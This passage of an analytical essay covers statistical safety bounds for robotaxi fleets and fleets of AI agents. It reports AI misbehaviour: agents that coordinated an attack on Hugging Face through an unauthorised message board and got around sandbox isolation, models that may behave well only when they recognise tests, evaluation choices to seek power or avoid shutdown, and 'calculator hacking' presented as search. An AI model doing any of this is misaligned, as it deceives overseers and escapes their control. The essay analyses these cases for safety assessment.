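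The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

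The ban is consistent with Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, which excludes freeways and counts only past injuries. The department was concerned about cars repeatedly driving into places where people are working, a danger that may not show up in a crash record until a car hits someone.

### Cars that stop together

Even without a faulty release, an outside event can affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited in the road (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025).

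About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for Waymo's entire fleet, which then had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The city received 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. Mobile data service also failed, so cars lost contact with the company. Nearly 1,600 stops lasted two minutes or longer, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

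A staff that can easily handle independent requests may be far too small when cars across a whole district request help at once. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies. But more staff would not have helped the cars that had lost their connection.

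On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless vehicles, so roughly a tenth of it may have stopped. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in a given hour, the probability that 100 would stop in the same hour would be below 10⁻²⁵⁰, so independent breakdowns can't explain the event.

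*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a strategy meant to minimise risk. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. If this explanation is right, the safety response spread the failure. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that has lost its connection, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars do it on busy roads. The column adds that a draft national standard would require cars to rely on their own systems when communication or remote help fails.

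Heavy traffic can have a similar effect. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### When tests repeat one another

Shared conditions also make a fleet's driving less informative. Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. If 100 of those passes are through the same closure, they are much the same test repeated.

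Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise average. For n tests in groups of m, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a fleet passes 10,000 closures 100 times each and ρ is 0.1, the million passages provide as much information as about 92,000 independent ones. Sending more cars through the same closures could never raise this number above 100,000, so the fleet has to encounter new closures to learn much more.

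The correction requires an estimate of ρ, which a record without failures can't provide. A cautious analyst can instead count each closure as a single test. If none of the 10,000 closures had a failure, and new closures resemble them, the 95% bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per closure. The same bound applies to the failure rate per passage, which can't be higher than the rate per closure, but it is 100 times looser than the 3 × 10⁻⁶ that a million independent passages would support.

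Camera images raise the same problem. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than one metre apart are strongly correlated and that images taken more than ten metres apart have little correlation. They describe these limits as ad hoc, and the choice between them changes the required number of images tenfold.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the assumption of independent tests. They let the assessor include doubts about independence in the prior and derive a conservative bound for software that has passed every test. They apply this method to a nuclear power plant's protection system, with different degrees of doubt. They find that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests even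 if its failure probability is unacceptably high.

A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Let P be the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no relevant fault. Let d be the chance that, if there is a fault, the tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail together. A faulty system that seldom fails would then almost certainly pass them all. However many tests the system passes, confidence that it has no fault can't rise above

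P / [P + (1 − P)d]

With P at 50% and d at 10%, the limit on confidence is 91%. If we knew the tests were independent, d would be zero and confidence could approach 100%.

The result is worse if the assessor can state only an overall 10% chance that the tests are this dependent, without knowing how that chance relates to faults. If P is 90%, the tests could be this dependent in exactly the cases where the system is faulty. In that worst case, d is 100% and no clean record raises confidence above the original 90%.

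### Attackers choose the scenario

The failure rate is an average over the scenarios a fleet meets in ordinary operation, but an attacker can choose the worst one. Suppose a car always crashes in a scenario that occurs on one trip in a billion. That scenario adds only 10⁻⁹ to the failure rate per trip, but an attacker who knows how to stage it can cause a crash on every attempt. The scenario is then up to a billion times more likely than in the developer's model, so the cap M from the section on model errors would have to be a billion. An attacker with a good simulator could find the scenario using the same search methods as developers.

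Attacks so far have mostly been a nuisance. In Denver, a man has stopped dozens of Waymo cars by pulling in front of them and surrounding them with traffic cones, which the cars treat as boundaries they may not cross. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he threw eggs at Waymos on seven occasions in October 2026 alone. Waymo puts the total cost at roughly $2,000. Avoiding coned-off areas is sensible in ordinary traffic, and Waymo needs its cars to do it more in construction zones.

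A guarantee that covers attacks must specify what the attacker can do, such as place objects on the road, order rides, jam the data link or tamper with a software update. Within those limits, the developer must assume the worst scenario instead of an average one. A proof that the car is safe in every scenario in a region Ω still holds if the attacker can produce only scenarios in Ω, because the proof does not depend on how often each scenario occurs.

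Multiplying the harm of an attack by its past frequency gives the developer only a weak estimate of future risk, because people copy a method that works, and it works on every car with the same software. The number of victims also depends on the type of attack. The man in Denver has to reach each car in person, while someone who tampered with an update could reach the whole fleet.

### Diversity, staged releases and limits on exposure

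One remedy is to run different software on different cars. Suppose the operator of the second fleet puts half its cars on one version and half on another, and each version has a 1% yearly chance of a faulty release. A faulty release then causes 100 failures instead of 200. If the faults are independent, the chance of 200 failures in a year falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of 100 rises to about 2%. Using two versions therefore makes the largest losses rarer but leaves the average at two failures a year.

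Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to expect less from using two versions. If a fifth of each version's faults also affect the other, the chance of 200 failures is about 0.2%, 20 times the chance with independent faults. Each version also has only half as many miles, so the bound from a clean record is twice as high.

Staged releases limit how many cars have a new fault before anyone notices it. Suppose a faulty release would cause 200 failures over six weeks across the whole fleet, or about 33 a week. If the operator first installs it on 10% of the cars for one week, it can expect about 3.3 failures and has a 96% chance of seeing at least one. With 1% of the cars, it would need ten weeks to have the same chance.

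Staging works only if the fault produces failures early and someone recognises them. Weeks of more limited use did not reveal the fault in the school bus software, which dates from 20 August 2025 and was on most cars by mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September. Staging also does little against faults that need an unusual trigger, such as a citywide power cut.

Limits on exposure can take effect faster than repairs. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA confirms that by the end of 20 April all of them had received an interim update that restricted driving in certain weather and changed their maps. Waymo cars still encountered floodwater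 in Atlanta a month later, and the company paused its service there. A weather limit protects cars only if the operator recognises the danger before they reach it.

An operator can cap the number of cars exposed to one cause without predicting when that cause will occur. If no more than 20 cars can be affected at once, and each fails at most once, the faulty release that would have caused 200 failures causes at most 20. The average falls from two failures a year to at most 0.2, so the cap reduces the total harm as well as the size of the worst event. The drawback is that the operator has to keep cars off the road or away from busy places. San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo.

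An operator can set such a cap based on how many requests its remote staff can handle. If 70 workers each need one minute per request and no car may wait in the road for more than five minutes, they can handle 350 cars that ask for help at once. A city with more cars than that needs more staff, faster answers or cars that can get out of the way without help.

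## Applying the methods to fleets of software agents

A language model generates text in response to a query. It becomes an agent when its developer lets it act through software, such as by running programs, editing files or sending messages. Thousands of copies can work at once, and they all have the same faults, like cars that run the same software release.

Software agents accumulate exposure much faster than cars. If an agent fails on one task in a million and its copies complete 100 million tasks a day, the developer can expect 100 failures a day. To expect no more than one failure a year, the developer would need an agent with a failure rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per task.

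Fast exposure also makes it easier to bound the failure rate. One day without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per task, before an update can make the record obsolete. But this evidence arrives only after release, and the bound holds only if someone notices every failure. A user may never find out that an agent invented a figure, whereas a car crash is hard to miss. Developers often use another language model to grade the results. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles.

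Tests before release are much smaller. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries, under several definitions of failure. Even if none of its 9,000 responses per model were failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which allows 33,000 failures a day at 100 million tasks a day. The responses come from only 90 prompts, so the bound would not cover other prompts.

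### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test of this size. Their method relies on the randomness in a model's responses. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply when it gets the same request again. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless in a single try, but it is riskier than one with a probability of one in a billion.

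The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw test queries from the distribution expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. For one specific harmful sentence, the tester can calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. For a broader behaviour, the tester has to sample many responses.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
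4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which is also used to predict crashes from near misses. Along the line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase.

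| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 100 million | 30% |

The chance of at least one failure depends on all the queries together. If their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and each query gets one response, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

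With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 10⁻⁵, this comes to 63%, although no single query is very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of Jones's team works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both with queries asking for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to almost three orders of magnitude.

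The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting misuse from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

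They also forecast misaligned actions, which are actions that conflict with what the developer wants. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or move its own data elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in cases where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

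These results are good enough to help a developer decide where to look for problems, but they are not a guarantee. The forecast has no confidence level, and Jones and colleagues leave estimates of its uncertainty to later work. Going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million a day would also mean extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, well beyond the range they tested.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

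They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test queries include the worst kinds of query. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while 100 million tasks include about 1,000 of them. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the other queries. This is the same error as in the example of the cyclist whom the importance sampler never found.

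Their remedy is to retrain the model to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three. A model may learn to lower its measured scores without becoming safer, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

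Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied a narrower problem, the chance that a random input would make a small model output one particular word or word fragment. They found the true probabilities by running more than four billion random inputs, and kept cases where the probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

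One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the rare output, while another, activation extrapolation, did not need to find such inputs. The main version of activation extrapolation recorded the model's internal state just before the output, split each state into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 states could give over four billion combinations. The method works only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might still work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure.

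In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) extended this work by applying multilevel splitting to the internal states of small models. They found that searching for inputs often gives an estimate of zero, while recombining internal states tends to overestimate rare probabilities. They suggest that cautious auditors may prefer the method that overestimates. However, a method whose estimates are usually too high gives an upper bound only if someone can prove how often they are too low.

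In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that larger models would give a harmful response to a given query. They used importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model whose internal state they had altered to make it more likely to comply. They could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

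*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. It treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a word with a known probability. A program searches the tree for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm, so it can show that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe.

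To get an upper bound that holds with certainty from the same tree, the program would have to find nearly all the harmless responses, which is impossible for long texts. If the most likely choice at each step has a probability of 90%, the most likely 100-word response has a probability of only 0.003%. Nazeri and colleagues get their upper bound from the usual sampling formula, which requires as many responses as before.

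Commercial models are harder to study because testers can see only their responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses, which waste computing power. They used multilevel splitting and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts by converting random numbers into words, so they knew the scenario distribution exactly, but real users do not write such prompts. They present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions rather than as failure rates in use.

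### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees on proof instead of sampling, using three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a guarantee, which may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The barrier certificates and model checkers in earlier sections follow the same pattern.

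Some software tasks suit this approach better than driving does. Suppose an agent manages a database, and the specification is that it never deletes a customer's record without a person's approval. The world model needs to cover only the commands the agent can send and how the database responds. The developer can place a small program between the agent and the database and prove that this program blocks every unapproved deletion. As in certified control, nobody has to analyse the neural network. The proof still assumes that the agent has no other route to the data and can't forge an approval.

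The approach is very hard to apply when harm depends on how people react. To prove that an agent's advice will not lead a user to injure herself, the developer needs a model of how people respond to any text the agent might write. No one has validated such a model. As in the earlier example of city traffic, an error of only one percentage point could raise the expected number of failures in 100 million tasks from one to a million.

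*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses part of this objection. It argues that the world model need not be complete, because the detail required depends on the specification. The model should be cautious where possible, and the developer can use several models instead of one. This answer is convincing when the specification concerns the machine's own actions, such as deleting a record, but much weaker when the harm would result from how people respond to the machine. A cautious model would have to assume that a reader might do anything after reading a message, and the verifier would then reject nearly every useful message.

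Open environments cause similar problems. An agent on the internet deals with programs that change without notice and people who look for weaknesses. The restricted environment it runs in may also contain an unknown flaw. The developer can monitor the assumptions, but an agent may send out private data before the monitor detects that one has failed.

Researchers have also begun to combine guarantees for different parts of an agent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) illustrates this with a robot directed by a language model. It assumes a 90% probability of success for the layer that keeps the robot within its operating domain and 92% for the layer that uses barrier functions to control its movements. If a task is safe only when both layers work, the combined guarantee can't exceed 90%, which would allow ten million failures over 100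 million tasks. These probabilities are examples and don't certify a real robot, but such bounds are far from the rates that a large fleet needs.

### Usage that changes

Sampling methods need test queries that resemble later use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested how well past conversations meet this need for ordinary chat. They had a new model write the next response in real conversations with an older model, and another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the release.

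Over three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

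Changes in what users ask therefore seem manageable for fairly common failures in chat. But this evidence comes from one company's conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Within a single release, misbehaviour rates often varied more than they did between successive models. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

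Simulation is still unlikely to include very rare failures. In their example, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily. Even a new kind of misbehaviour with a rate of 0.003%, roughly the lowest they set out to detect, would occur 3,000 times a day at that service.

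Williams and colleagues suggest publishing such predictions in system cards, the documents that developers release with new models. Outsiders could then compare the predictions with what happens. But the predictions are point estimates, so a safety case that used them would still need an upper bound with a stated confidence level.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate than chat because their actions change files and other systems. A developer can't safely test whether an agent does damage by running it on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool use. Another model, asked to tell real coding sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated sessions therefore look realistic,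 but this doesn't establish that rare events, such as a tool failure that leads the agent to do something harmful, occur as often in simulation as in reality.

### Users who search for failures

An attacker can search software agents for failures with little effort. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, an attacker who submits it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

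Angell and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the model's training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

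A bound on the failure rate per query therefore helps against such users only if their attempts are limited. With a limit of 100 attempts, the chance in the example falls to 1%. But attackers can open more accounts, and once one of them finds wording that works, others can copy it. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses, so their forecasts don't cover this.

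### Models that recognise tests

Clean test results mean less if a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests that it recognises, which make up a share r of the total. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so after n tests without a failure the 95% bound becomes

3.00 / [(1 − r)n]

If the model recognises 99% of a million tests, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

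Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model to measure how recognisable tests are. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated conversations, the share was within a factor of 2.6 of that, so at most 14%. Even if the model behaved well in every simulated conversation it recognised as a test, a million simulated conversations would still provide as much evidence as 860,000 that it did not recognise.

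These figures measure whether a model could recognise a test, not whether it would behave differently if it did. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use. A model might misbehave only after a signal that never appears in tests, such as access to a live payment system. Such a model would pass any number of tests, and the bound would be wrong.

### Agents that influence one another

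Multiplying a failure rate by the number of tasks gives the right total only if the rate stays the same when many agents work at once. An incident in July 2026 showed how badly this assumption can fail. Over several days, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents coordinated the attack on a shared message board that no one had authorised. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate.

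Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate it from other systems, so an analyst might have treated the agents as 1,200 independent trials.

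Suppose tests of single agents correctly show that each has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an attack. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the expected number of attackers is 0.12. If the agents can communicate and any attack draws in 700 of them, the chance of an attack is 11% and the expected number of attackers is 79, about 660 times as many. Tests of single agents would not reveal this increase.

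The size of the fleet can also change the result. Let R be the average number of other agents that each misbehaving agent causes to misbehave. If R is below 1, one initial failure grows to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, which is two for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the misbehaviour can spread until it reaches most of the agents that share a channel. R may rise with the number of agents that can read a message. If R is 0.2 in a pilot with 100 agents and grows in proportion to the fleet, it will be 2 with 1,000 agents, and a pilot with few failures would be a poor guide to the full fleet.

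A developer can limit how many agents one failure can reach by dividing them into small groups that can't communicate with each other. But the July agents found a way to communicate between separate sandboxes, so the guarantee also has to include the probability that the separation fails. The developer has to test all the agents together, and a run with 1,200 agents counts as one test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one such run in 100 leads to a joint attack, the developer would need 299 runs without one.
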